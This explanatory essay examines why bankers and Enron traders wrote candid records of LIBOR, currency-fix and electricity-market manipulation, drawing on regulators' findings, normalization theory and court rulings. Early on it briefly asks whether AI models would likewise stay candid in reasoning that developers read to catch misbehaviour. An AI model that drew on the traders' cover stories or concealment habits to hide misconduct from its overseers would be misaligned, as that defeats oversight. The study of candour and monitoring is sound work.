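# Why traders and executives wrote candid records of their own manipulation, and whether AI systems would do the same

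## What was written, and how the benchmarks worked

The now-discontinued London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was for decades the interest rate that banks around the world wrote into loans and financial contracts. Regulators in Britain and the United States found that traders at several of the banks that set it had tried for years to move it in their own favour. Other traders tried to do the same to the daily benchmark rates for currencies, and some years earlier the US energy company Enron had manipulated California's electricity market, partly by feeding it false information. In all three cases, people described what they were doing, often cheerfully, in saved chats and emails and recorded phone calls, which investigators later used against them. By 2022, the US Justice Department's work on LIBOR had led to about $8.5 billion in fines and penalties and the prosecution of more than 20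 people, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2022), though juries acquitted many of those who stood trial and appeal courts cleared others.

Some of the frankest messages come from the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In August 2007 a senior yen trader there wrote that it was "just amazing how libor fixing can make you that much money". That December the manager of the yen business asked for the bank's estimate to be "nice and low". Two days later, on hearing that other banks had submitted high estimates, he complained of "pure manipulation going on". A year later, a Swiss franc trader asked a colleague for a low six-month rate. The colleague asked what it was worth, the trader offered some sushi rolls from the day before, and the bank submitted the low rate. The CFTC (2013), the US regulator of derivatives markets, published these exchanges when RBS agreed to pay it $325 million.

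A candid record is a stored message, email or call in which someone plainly describes conduct that could be used against them. Such records are close to the best evidence an investigator can hope for, yet the traders and executives produced them several times a week on their employers' systems. Why they did so has recently become relevant to AI as well. AI models write out a lot of text while they work towards an answer, and their developers read it partly to catch misbehaviour, so it matters what makes a writer candid and what makes them stop being candid.

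### How LIBOR worked

LIBOR was an average of borrowing rates reported by banks. Each business day, between 11:00 and 11:10 in London, every bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11:00, if it were to ask for offers and accept them. The British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran the benchmark, collected these rates for ten currencies and for periods from overnight to twelve months. The panels for the dollar, sterling and the yen each had sixteen banks. The data company Thomson Reuters ranked the sixteen figures, discarded the highest four and the lowest four, and published the mean of the remaining eight. *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judgment that quashed the convictions of two former traders, describes this procedure.

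The question was hypothetical. Even if a bank had borrowed nothing that morning, or had seen different rates from different lenders, the employee who sent in its estimate, known as the submitter, still had to come up with a number. James King, who submitted most of Deutsche Bank's dollar figures, described his method at a New York trial, and his testimony appears in the US appeal ruling *USA v. Connolly* (Second Circuit, 2022). He started from a spreadsheet fed by market prices and then consulted five brokers, whose firms match trades between banks and pass market information among them. Some days he used the spreadsheet's figure, some days a broker's, and some days something in between. On many days, then, several numbers were defensible, and a submitter could lean towards one end of the range without submitting an absurd number.

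Manipulating LIBOR was profitable because of the contracts that depended on it. The UK Supreme Court, citing a 2012 official review, put their total face value at well over $300 trillion. Many were interest rate swaps. In a simple swap, one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum, the other pays a floating rate such as LIBOR on the same sum, and only the difference between the two payments changes hands. Because the notional sum is never exchanged, it can be enormous, and a tiny change in LIBOR then shifts a noticeable amount of cash from one party to the other.

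Banks had two reasons to skew the rates they submitted. During the financial crisis, some submitted rates that were too low because a high borrowing cost would have looked like a sign of distress. Bankers called this lowballing. The other reason was to help a trader's position in swaps and similar contracts, which could benefit from either a higher or a lower rate.

### What one submission could do

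In November 2005, Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed Michael Curtler, who was handling the bank's dollar submissions in London. Connolly wrote that his side "WOULD PREFER IT HIGHER", because they were due to receive payments based on one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion. Curtler had expected to submit 4.29 per cent. He submitted 4.295 and wrote back, "we went in 295 for u". A jury convicted Connolly over other requests like this one, but the Second Circuit reversed the convictions because prosecutors had not proved that the submissions were false.

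That morning Deutsche Bank's figure was among the middle eight, and the other seven were all 4.29. So the calculation ran:

(7 × 4.29 + 4.295) ÷ 8 = 4.290625

Thomson Reuters published 4.29063. Without the favour it would have published 4.29. Curtler had raised his own figure by half a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent), and because seven other banks shared the average, LIBOR rose by a sixteenth of a basis point. If the whole $15 billion was priced off that day's rate, the gain for the month was:

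0.000625% × $15,000,000,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $7,800

This is a small sum for a bank, and it came from the counterparties to the contracts, but getting it took only two short emails. A full basis point on the published rate would have been worth $125,000 on the same position. Curtler testified that the usual adjustment was half a basis point. Such requests were frequent, and the CFTC found hundreds of attempts at RBS alone between 2006 and 2010.

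Dropping the top and bottom quarters gave only limited protection. Suppose Deutsche Bank had submitted 5 per cent that morning. Its figure would have been discarded with the top four, but the lowest of the original top four would have moved into the average. That number must have been at least 4.295, since it had ranked at or above Deutsche Bank's real submission, so LIBOR would have risen by at least as much as it actually did. The trimming limited how far one bank could move the rate. Two or more banks acting together could move it further, and so could a trader who persuaded a broker to suggest a convenient rate to several submitters at once. A bank's own figure also often counted directly. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* against RBS, the bank's one-month yen submissions entered the final average between 74 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the year.

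### Why the gain needed a request

A submitter who wanted to help a trader needed to know which way the trader wanted the rate to move and, preferably, the size of the position. Whether a trading book profits from a higher or a lower rate depends on which contracts come due that day, so the answer can change overnight. On 14 September 2009 an RBS yen trader asked for high three-month and six-month rates; the next day he wanted them lower, and the submitter told him to make up his mind. One of Connolly's traders testified that Connolly had told him to email the cash desk in London and "let them know which way around and how much". The time difference was a good reason to put requests in writing, since 11 a.m. in London is 6 a.m. in New York.

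Lowballing needed much less of this. The desired direction was always down, so one standing instruction could cover months.

Whether a request left a written record also depended on where people sat. From October 2006 RBS seated its derivatives traders with the submitters, so a trader could make a request by turning round in his chair. In the spring of 2009 the bank moved them to separate desks for business reasons unrelated to compliance, and the CFTC found that the traders then made more of their requests by chat and instant message. A submitter who traded on his own account did not need to ask anybody. Curtler testified that he also skewed submissions to suit his own positions, and a decision like that need not leave a written record. The surviving records therefore mostly show manipulation between people who sat apart, and largely miss what one person could do alone or two could arrange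 by talking.

This explains why traders sent messages like "high 3s and 6s please", which contains little beyond the request itself, but it doesn't explain why they also mentioned sushi or remarked on how much money the manipulation made.

### Currency fixes

A currency fix is the day's benchmark exchange rate. It is calculated from real trades in a short window, so moving it takes actual buying or selling. For some currency pairs, the 4 pm London fix was based on trades on a single electronic platform from 30 seconds before the hour to 30 seconds after. Clients often asked a bank in advance to sell them currency at whatever the fix turned out to be. The bank then had to buy that currency itself, and it made a profit if it paid less on average than the fix. Its own buying, if heavy enough and well timed, could push the fix up. The *Final Notice* (2014) to Citibank from Britain's Financial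 Conduct Authority (FCA) describes one such day, at the separate European Central Bank fix at 1:15 pm. Citi needed to buy a net €83 million for its clients. Traders at five banks told each other in chat rooms whether they had orders to buy or sell. Two of the banks passed their buying orders to Citi, others got their selling orders out of its way, and Citi added further trades until it had €542 million to buy. In the half-minute or so around 1:15, it made 73 per cent of all purchases on the platform. Its last and largest order was at 1.3222 dollars to the euro, the fix came out at 1.3222, and Citi made $99,000. The FCA's findings are against the bank and name no individual trader. This scheme also depended on messages, because the other traders had to know Citi was buying before they could help it.

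### Enron in California

California's restructured power market had an exchange that auctioned power for each hour of the following day, and a grid operator that checked whether the lines could carry the resulting flows and bought extra power at the last minute to keep supply and demand equal. Every supplier had to send the operator a schedule in which generation matched demand. Enron's traders found ways round this and gave them names. In "Fat Boy" they overstated the demand they meant to serve, which left surplus power to sell into the last-minute market. Energy Risk's *Enron's California schemes haunt regulators 15 years later* explains that "Ricochet" sent Californian power out of the state on paper and brought it back as though it came from elsewhere, while "Death Star" collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any. Traders could also profit without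 disguise by buying power at $250 a megawatt-hour in California and selling it for $1,200 outside, according to an internal memo quoted by Sheldon Rampton of the website PR Watch. Timothy Belden, who had run the trading desk, pleaded guilty to a federal fraud charge in 2002. Staff of the federal energy regulator concluded in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) that many of the strategies broke the market's rules against gaming, though they blamed the crisis itself mainly on a shortage of supply and a badly designed market.

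### Where the words were kept

The LIBOR records are mostly emails, internal instant messages and chats on Bloomberg terminals, which traders use to follow prices and talk to one another. They also include recorded phone calls. In one from June 2009, a broker tells an RBS trader which banks he has already spoken to about getting rates lower. Currency traders favoured chat rooms that stayed open for days or months. Anyone newly invited could scroll back through the whole conversation, so the participants could hardly have thought their messages would disappear. The Enron records include emails, taped calls and memos by the company's own lawyers.

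### Five explanations

The traders may have been candid because the conduct had become routine, and asking for a high rate felt like ordinary desk business. Another explanation is that they saw nothing to hide because they thought they were legitimately choosing among defensible numbers. Much of the talk may have been banter, with people joking, showing off or keeping up a friendship. They may also have been writing for the colleague who would receive the message, without imagining that an investigator would read it. Or they may have had to write explicitly, because whoever was doing the favour needed to know the direction, size and timing.

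Several of these can be true of a single message. The sushi exchange is a joke and a working instruction, and it reads like something both parties had done before. Different ones can also be true of different people in the same trade. Three former Deutsche Bank employees who cooperated with US prosecutors, including King and Curtler, testified that they knew at the time that what they were doing was wrong. Tom Hayes, the yen trader at the centre of the 2025 judgment, admitted trying to get submitters to pick the number within a range that suited him, but denied ever seeking one they did not genuinely believe.

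## The view that misconduct had become routine

If asking for a high or low LIBOR was an ordinary part of the working day, a trader had no more reason to disguise the request than any other work message. When a group comes to treat rule-breaking as ordinary work, this is called normalization. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in a study of the Challenger disaster, and the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand later described how deliberate corruption can become ordinary too.

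### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because O-rings, rubber-like seals in a booster rocket, had failed. The official inquiry suggested that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had knowingly broken internal rules to launch on time. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that this looked like a good case for her book on organizational misconduct, so she compared three of the alleged violations with NASA's written procedures. More than a year into the project, she discovered that the managers had been following the rules.

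She then traced the decisions about the boosters back to 1977, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the O-rings, studied it, tried a repair and approved the next flight. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each time, the engineers judged new damage against the level they had accepted before rather than the original standard, so the limit rose gradually without anyone deciding to raise it.

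Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, challenged the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. She argued that researchers had often assumed this but seldom tested it, and cited a review of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. There is also some evidence for the model, since executives in a famous price-fixing case among American makers of heavy electrical equipment admitted they had known at the time that their collusion was illegal.

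The two theories imply different written records. People who weigh the chance of punishment would avoid writing down anything incriminating, because a written admission makes punishment more likely, while people who see nothing wrong with their conduct would write about it as freely as about anything else. NASA's staff did write freely, which is why Vaughan could reconstruct nearly a decade of their reasoning.

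The comparison with traders has an obvious weakness, though. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. The engineers believed they were assessing risk properly and gained nothing from a damaged seal. A trader who wants a low LIBOR because he has a large payment coming due knows that his reason is unrelated to his bank's borrowing costs.

### How corruption becomes ordinary

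Ashforth and Anand's 2003 paper on the normalization of corruption deals with this harder case. It describes three processes that reinforce one another: institutionalization, rationalization and socialization.

Institutionalization turns a single corrupt decision into a procedure. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, summarizes it as corruption that starts with leaders and then becomes part of the organization's routines. In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand gives the example of a large American pharmacy chain. Medicare, the public health insurer, wrongly refused about a tenth of the chain's claims, so an official had staff submit every tenth claim twice. Years after the official had left, clerks were still duplicating claims without knowing why. Where misconduct has become routine in this way, messages are likely to be short and dull, with instructions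 but no reasons, even when the writer is filling in for an absent colleague.

People who rationalize misconduct tell a story that makes it acceptable. At the pharmacy, the story was that the company was only recovering money it was owed. Anand points out that such stories are meant for insiders, so they need only convince the group. In their 2004 paper *Business as usual*, Anand, Ashforth and Mahendra Joshi add that employees can use these stories collectively to neutralize regret. We would therefore expect the messages to contain excuses, or talk of limits that the writer would never cross. Excuses are slightly awkward for the larger theory, because someone who finds an act completely ordinary shouldn't need one. They suggest that the group is still working to keep the act feeling ordinary.

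Veterans socialize newcomers into the practice by modeling it, attributing their doubts to naivety, and praising cooperation as "aggressive" or "loyal". They make pointed remarks to anyone who holds out, and later ignore them. Anand says these techniques have "a strong pretend quality", because everyone acts as though the conduct were permissible. Written records should therefore contain veterans' phrases repeated by juniors, praise for people who help, and irritation with people who don't.

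### The RBS desks

In April 2009 a yen trader at RBS asked the submitter for "high 6s low 3s please", meaning a high six-month rate and a low three-month rate, and the submitter answered "np", for "no problem". Much of what the CFTC published about RBS looks like this exchange, and many of the hundreds of requests there were about as short. Traders also made requests aloud on the trading floors in London and Asia, at times with a manager present.

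The submitter regularly asked the Swiss franc trader, without waiting for a request, what rate he wanted that day. In February 2009 a junior colleague asked the same trader whether he wanted "anyting special" in Swiss francs. The junior had evidently learned that checking with the trader was part of preparing the figures. RBS had not trained its submitters in how to set LIBOR, so they had little to learn from except what their colleagues did.

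The manager of the yen business took part too. In August 2007 he asked a London trader, who was also the backup submitter, where he was putting the rates. The trader gave two figures and said one was probably too high, but that he had "wanted high fixes today". The trader invited the manager to share his preferences each day, and the manager agreed.

That December the manager wanted low rates, but the backup submitter was setting high ones to suit his own position. Through a third trader, the manager asked how big the submitter's position was. It was 50 billion yen that day. The manager replied that his side had 120 billion and asked the third trader to pass that on. He said he would accept the submissions as long as they were "fair", but complained that these were far above where the market was trading. Still, much of the argument was over whose position was larger, as in an ordinary dispute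 between departments. When he asked that month for a "nice and low" estimate, he added that it should be "within the acceptable bounds", the kind of limit Ashforth and Anand's theory would predict.

Other traders handled conflicts similarly. In March 2008 two of them complained about a low submission that one estimated would cost them £200,000. They thought the colleague who had asked for it should have agreed it with them first. In June 2009 the submitter raised the six-month rate when they had expected him to lower it. They wondered whether he had been away from his desk, or whether the submitters did this deliberately to show that they wouldn't take orders. In the part of the chat that the CFTC quotes, neither suggested that he might have entered the rate he believed was right, which is strong evidence that they had come to see manipulation as normal.

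The source has limits because RBS settled without admitting or denying the findings, except where it admitted them in related cases, and the regulator chose which chats to print.

### Two thousand requests at UBS

In December 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined the Swiss bank UBS £160 million and published a much fuller count. Between 2005 and 2010 UBS traders made at least 1,900 documented requests about yen LIBOR. More than 800 went to colleagues inside UBS, more than 1,000 to brokers and more than 80 to traders at other banks. Over 115 more concerned LIBOR in other currencies or Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. The Global Treasurer's *UBS to Pay US$1.5bn in Fines for Libor Rate Manipulation* (2012) gives the regulator's total as at least 2,000, excluding spoken requests.

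These figures count requests, not messages. A message asking for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate counted as two, and one that just said "low" usually counted as three. Even so, 2,000 requests over six years is more than one per working day. One yen trader made over 450 in 2007.

About 40 people at UBS, 11 of them managers, made or received requests to manipulate rates. Two other managers and five senior managers knew of the practice. Some of the discussion took place in open chat rooms and group emails that included at least 70 more employees. When one trader asked the manager overseeing yen submissions to keep two rates high, the manager replied, "standing order, sir". The FSA concluded that many people considered the manipulation "a normal and acceptable business practice". This is the regulator's interpretation, from a settlement with the bank that names no individual,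 but the number of people involved makes it plausible.

A conversation from 16 April 2008 also supports this view. That day the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about whether banks were submitting honest LIBOR figures. A UBS manager recommended the "great article" about "the libor problem" to a submitter, who was already reading it. About two hours later the submitter asked the manager whether he had any interest in where sterling LIBOR went. The manager asked for a higher rate, and the submitter agreed.

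The bank's attempts at control did not disrupt this routine. UBS reviewed its procedures in 2008 and made four managers who already knew about the manipulation responsible for the integrity of its submissions. The bank then neglected to send the new procedures to anyone except the people who had helped write them. Five internal audits of the trading business during those years also missed the manipulation.

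### Bankers and coin tosses

If dishonesty comes more from the job than from the person, reminding people of their job should make them less honest. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Nature, 2014). One group answered seven questions about their work, such as what they did at the bank, and the other answered seven about everyday life, such as how much television they watched.

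Each participant then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win, and each win was worth about $20. To imitate competition at work, the researchers paid participants only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports from a group should average about 50 per cent wins.

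Bankers who had answered the everyday questions reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, which is close to honest. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent. About half the tosses should have lost, so this group reported roughly one in six losing tosses as wins. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. They reported in Nature in 2019 that the reminder made no significant difference. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to take part in such a study may be more honest than those that refuse. That is possible, but the evidence for the original finding still comes from one bank.

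The failed replication mostly weakens the broader claim that banking itself makes people cheat. It matters less for normalization, because Vaughan, Ashforth and Anand describe what happens within a particular group over time, and their theories don't require every bank to have a dishonest culture. We can learn little about candour from either experiment, since a participant who lied about a coin toss never had to put the lie into words for a colleague.

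### Where routine falls short

Normalization explains the lack of shame in these records quite well, but it has more trouble explaining the signs that the writers expected other people to object. They were hiding the conduct from the market while describing it in saved chats. In April 2008 the British Bankers' Association phoned an RBS trader about an unusually low six-month yen rate. In the chat that followed, the senior yen trader planned to tell anyone who complained that RBS had lowered several of its rates because its credit was so good. In July 2009 a broker warned a UBS trader that a sudden large drop in the bank's rate would "look v fishy", and the trader promised to stagger it.

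Members of a group can treat a practice as normal while keeping it secret from outsiders. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company whose employees accepted lying as an intrinsic part of their work, and they extended Ashforth and Anand's model to cover it. But members who know that outsiders would object have a reason to be careful about what they save. In June 2009, a submitter at UBS used a chat room with 58 participants to openly invite colleagues to send him requests. A manager privately told him to be careful, and he agreed that they shouldn't have discussed it in a public chat. Neither seems to have worried that their private chat was also stored.

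Routine also doesn't explain why people wrote instead of talking. NASA's culture valued record-keeping, but RBS did not require its submitters to document how they arrived at a rate. A lack of shame removes one reason to keep quiet without giving anyone a reason to write. The executives in the electrical equipment case had also been fixing prices for years as a normal part of their jobs, and long habit made them better at hiding it. They called their meetings "choir practice", disguised the attendance list as a Christmas card list and phoned one another from public telephones.

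A practice that is routine enough may need hardly any messages. UBS rounded all its Swiss franc submissions by a quarter to a half of a basis point in whichever direction helped its traders. This was probably the bank's most institutionalized manipulation, and the FSA found only about six documented requests in that currency. It found more than 800 internal requests in yen, where traders had to keep asking because their wishes changed from day to day. The pharmacy clerks could also keep duplicating claims without anyone telling them to.

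Real refusals seem to have been rare. In less than three weeks in early 2007, one UBS trader made at least 34 requests to the bank's own yen submitters, and they agreed to all of them. At RBS, the submitter first answered "NO" to the request that ended with sushi, but he was probably teasing and gave in within a few lines.

Two months later the manager who had spoken of a standing order did set a limit. He told the same trader that an "unbiased" three-month figure would be about 0.69 per cent and that he didn't mind helping, but he would not go seven basis points from the truth, because that would get UBS banned. The bank submitted a figure two basis points below the unbiased one. The manager was weighing the benefit of a false figure against the risk of punishment, much as the amoral calculator model would predict, but the model would not predict that he would do so in writing.

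A submitter of UBS's dollar rates went further and refused a trader's request. The FSA doesn't give his reason. When the bank reviewed its LIBOR process in 2008, it asked him to check whether his own submissions had favoured its trading positions. He did the analysis but left out the request he had refused. It isn't clear why he refused it if he thought such requests were ordinary, or why he didn't use the review to report it if he thought they were serious misconduct.

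## The view that they believed the practice was legitimate

A submitter might grant one request and refuse the next because he thought a range of rates would be honest that morning and only the second request was for a rate outside that range. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup between 2006 and 2010, defended himself on this basis. If he believed it, he had little reason to hide his requests.

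### Hayes's account

Hayes explained himself at length in early 2013, in interviews with Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO). He faced possible extradition to the United States, and had agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty to any charges that followed. He withdrew from the agreement that October and then pleaded not guilty, but he gave the same explanation at his trial. The UK Supreme Court quotes that explanation in the judgment that quashed his convictions.

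Hayes said that on a given morning a bank might be able to borrow at anywhere from 1.21 to 1.25 per cent, depending on the time and the amount, and that a submitter could truthfully report any rate in that range. When he asked for a low rate, he meant that a submitter choosing between 1.23 and 1.24 should choose 1.23. He wanted brokers to favour the lower figure too when banks asked them where LIBOR ought to be. He said that he "very, very, very rarely" named a specific rate, and that it would have been wrong to ask anyone for 4 per cent or half a per cent.

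Hayes had other reasons for thinking the practice acceptable, which the judge summarized for the jury. He said that nobody had trained him in how LIBOR worked and that his employers had encouraged him to act as he did. He had seen other banks choose rates that suited their own trades, and he knew that some were lowballing.

Someone who believed all this would write his requests as openly as any other message. He might mention limits, since the idea depends on staying within a range. He would not need a cover story, because people who think they are following the rules can give the real reason when asked. Under normalization, by contrast, a group that has grown used to breaking rules may still lie to outsiders about it. Silence alone would be weak evidence against this view, since traders hide their positions from competitors for ordinary commercial reasons, but a false explanation would be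 stronger evidence.

Hayes gave this account after his arrest, which obviously weakens it, but he did not invent the idea. Carlo Palombo, who traded euro derivatives at Barclays, admitted trying to influence the bank's Euribor submissions and relied on the same argument. His lawyers obtained statements from people who had designed Euribor, including Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of its Code of Conduct. Bömcke said that on many days several rates were equally correct, and that a bank could choose the higher or lower one for commercial reasons as long as one top bank could really lend to another at that rate. The designers had expected the opinions of 64 banks to balance out. A trader in his twenties could easily have shared the view of the code's main author.

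### What the jury heard in 2015

The SFO charged Hayes with conspiracy to defraud, which means agreeing with someone else to cause another person a loss by dishonest means. The prosecution alleged that the dishonest means were LIBOR submissions that were "false or misleading". Parliament did not create a specific offence of making misleading statements about benchmarks until 2012.

A submitted rate can be true or false only because the submitter is taken to be saying that he thinks the bank could borrow at that rate. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Hayes intended submitters to enter rates at which they did not think their banks could borrow. His wish to profit would be a motive for this, but it would not prove that he intended it.

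The trial judge, Mr Justice Cooke, merged the two. He told the jury that, as a matter of law, a bank could not let its trading interests influence its submission at all. If a submitter had taken them into account, his figure was not a genuine assessment of the bank's borrowing rate, even if he would have entered the same figure anyway. Hayes had already admitted asking submitters to help his trades, so this direction settled the point against him. His lawyers asked the judge to change the direction before the jury retired, but he refused.

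That left the question of dishonesty. The jurors had to decide whether ordinary honest people would regard Hayes's conduct as dishonest, and whether he must have realized this. They were to ignore the standards of the market, even if every banker in it thought the practice acceptable. They convicted him on all eight counts, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11.

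The Supreme Court explains why the verdict is unreliable even as a finding that Hayes knew he was doing wrong. Cooke had repeatedly said that LIBOR required an "honest assessment", and that no assessment influenced by trading interests could be honest. A juror could easily have concluded that anyone who asked for such an assessment must be dishonest, without considering what Hayes himself had thought.

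### The American ruling

In 2018 a New York jury convicted Matthew Connolly, the Deutsche Bank supervisor who asked for a higher rate on $15 billion, and his co-defendant, Gavin Black. The prosecution had argued that each day had one true rate. "You borrow at the lowest rate. There's no range," a prosecutor told the jury.

The Second Circuit rejected the idea of a single correct rate in January 2022 because the trial evidence had shown a range. A LIBOR submission was supposed to state the rate at which a bank *could* borrow. The court held that if Deutsche Bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at the rate it submitted, the submission was true whatever the motive. The prosecutors had not shown that any of the rates failed this test, so the court replaced the convictions with acquittals. The US case against Hayes then ended as well.

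The ruling also led the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, to send Hayes's and Palombo's convictions back to the Court of Appeal in 2023. The court upheld them in 2024. The judges also made a new argument, that a bank with several offers would accept the cheapest, so only the cheapest rate could be the right answer.

### What the Supreme Court decided

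On 23 July 2025 five Supreme Court judges unanimously quashed both men's convictions. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, first rejected the cheapest-rate argument. Submitters usually had no offers to go on, so a submitter might reasonably conclude only that the bank would have paid somewhere between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent. Entering 2.50 every time would mean assuming the best possible outcome, which Lord Leggatt called "irrational optimism".

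Hayes was right that there was often a range, but the Supreme Court did not adopt the American test. Under that test, no inflated submission could be false, because a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate if it is willing to. In English law, a submitted rate is a statement of the submitter's opinion, and it is false if he does not hold that opinion. Hayes's lawyers accepted this at the final appeal, although before his trial they had argued for something closer to the American position.

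The court held that whether a submission was genuine depended on what the submitter believed, a question of fact that the jury should have decided. The jurors could have treated a trader's influence as evidence that the submitter did not believe his own figure, but the judge should not have told them that the law required this conclusion.

The difference between the rulings is clearest in a hypothetical case where the bank could have borrowed at any rate from 2.50 to 2.53 per cent, a trader asks for a high rate, and the submitter enters 2.53.

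| What the submitter thought | Direction to Hayes's jury, 2015 | US appeal ruling, 2022 | UK Supreme Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He considered the request but would have entered 2.53 anyway | Not genuine | Not false | For the jury, though Lord Leggatt found it hard to see how it could be false |
| He thought any figure in the range was equally likely to be right | Not genuine | Not false | For the jury, which might accept that 2.53 was a genuine opinion |
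| He thought the right answer was 2.50 and did not believe 2.53 | Not genuine | Not false | False, if the jury is sure that this is what he thought |

Lord Leggatt also wrote that in each case there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted. Much of the evidence against Hayes came from his own interviews with the SFO. The convictions were unsafe because a jury that heard the correct law would not have been bound to find either man guilty. The court therefore left open what Hayes had believed.

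Another problem with Palombo's trial was that the judge told the jury it had always been contrary to the law of England and Wales to take commercial interests into account. The Court of Appeal had first said so in January 2018, years after the events. The conduct broke only a contract, governed by Belgian law, between Barclays and the bodies that ran Euribor, but a juror would naturally have understood the judge to mean criminal law. The prosecution did not suggest that Palombo had ever read the Code.

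The judges, however, agreed with the lower courts that the Euribor Code did not allow trading interests to influence a submission, despite what Bömcke had said. Lord Leggatt compared the submitter to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks and gives it 80 because the parents have promised a reward. The teacher may sincerely think 80 is a fair mark, but nobody would consider that a good excuse. He added that LIBOR's definition would also prohibit such influence if it had legal force, but he did not decide whether it did.

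The comparison is persuasive about what the rules required, but it doesn't show what a trader believed. It may even explain how an intelligent person could get the rules wrong. A teacher who gives an essay a mark he thinks it deserves may not feel he has lied to anyone, and his reason for choosing that mark is easy to overlook.

### The other convictions

Between 2013 and 2019 the SFO prosecuted 20 people for trying to influence LIBOR or Euribor. Juries acquitted 11 of them, including six brokers accused of conspiring with Hayes, and convicted seven. The other two pleaded guilty.

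The courts have now quashed all seven jury convictions. On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed those of Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham, all formerly of Barclays. The CCRC (2026), which had referred their cases, said it had found nothing to distinguish them from those of Hayes and Palombo. Mathew and Bermingham had submitted rates themselves, so in their cases the submitter whose belief was at issue was the defendant.

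Two days later the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty to rigging Euribor. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that he argued he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis. The judges said they would give their reasons later. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court have now quashed eight of the nine convictions. The ninth is that of a former Barclays employee who pleaded guilty in the dollar LIBOR case.

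Bittar pleaded guilty, but his plea is weaker evidence than usual that he knew he had done wrong. He had argued that the Euribor Code allowed banks to consider their trading interests, and he pleaded guilty only after the Court of Appeal had ruled against him. By then he may have been admitting only that he had influenced submissions, which the courts had ruled was enough for guilt, and not that he had asked anyone for a figure they did not believe.

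### Limits and haggling at RBS

The trials thus settled very little about whether the traders believed the practice was legitimate, and the messages from the time are better evidence. The CFTC's *In the Matter of The Royal Bank of Scotland plc* includes messages from RBS, some of which fit Hayes's account well.

The best example is the exchange in December 2007 when the yen manager asked for a "nice and low" submission. The trader setting the rates that day suggested 1.02 per cent or lower for six months. The manager asked for lower, and the trader offered 1.01 but said he couldn't really go much lower than that. The manager then asked for lower rates generally, "within the acceptable bounds". Both men seem to have thought that the market allowed them some choice, but not to go much below 1.01. Ten days later the manager said he would accept submissions if they were "fair", which supports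 this reading.

But "acceptable" could mean either a rate at which RBS could really borrow or one that was not odd enough to raise questions. In August the manager had asked the backup submitter whether his figures were "close to consensus". That fits the second meaning a little better, because a bank was supposed to report its own borrowing rate without reference to other banks' rates.

The messages about Swiss francs are harder to reconcile with Hayes's account. On 30 January 2009 the Swiss franc trader asked for a high three-month rate. The submitter replied with 0.50, followed by two question marks, and then typed 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The trader typed 0.54 eight times, and the submitter gave in. That March the submitter proposed 0.40 for three months and 0.52 for six. The trader asked for 0.41 and 0.53 instead, and got both.

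The submitter kept raising his figure although nobody had told him anything new about the market, so any opinion he had about the rate had little influence on the result. He may still have considered all of these figures honest estimates, since they differ by only a few hundredths of a per cent and it was hard in early 2009 to work out what a bank would pay to borrow. But Hayes's defence works best for a submitter who has first narrowed the answer to a small range and found no reason to prefer one figure in it over another, and this submitter seems to have started by asking what the trader wanted.

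Hayes also emphasized that he asked only for "high" or "low", whereas traders at RBS often asked for a change of a set size, such as one basis point down on the three-month rate. The difference matters less than it seems. A submitter asked for "low" can choose the bottom of what he considers the range. One asked for "one lower" has already chosen a figure and is being asked to move away from it, which he can do honestly only if he thinks the new figure is just as good.

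The clearest evidence that a bank submitted something other than its best estimate comes from UBS, which submitted a rate two basis points below the figure its own manager called "unbiased". Even he might have said that UBS could borrow at the lower rate, but he knew the bank wasn't submitting his best estimate. A jury could reasonably convict on this evidence, although it might also hesitate over such a small difference.

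Most of the surviving messages are much less useful, because they come from the traders who made the requests. The legal question concerns the submitter's opinion, which can't be inferred from a message like "low 6m please". A trader in Tokyo might have sincerely assumed that the submitter in London would keep to honest figures, while the submitter, also sincere, thought the number did not matter.

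### The prepared explanation

The cover story that RBS's senior yen trader planned in April 2008 doesn't fit well with Hayes's account. The trader had just boasted that the bank's low six-month submission had moved the whole LIBOR rate. The backup submitter in London told him that the British Bankers' Association had phoned before publishing the rates, but only to check the figure.

The senior trader relaxed, but predicted that some hedge funds would complain the next day. If they did, he said, RBS would tell them that it had lowered its rates for every borrowing period because its credit was so good. He joked that this would also be a good way to boost the share price.

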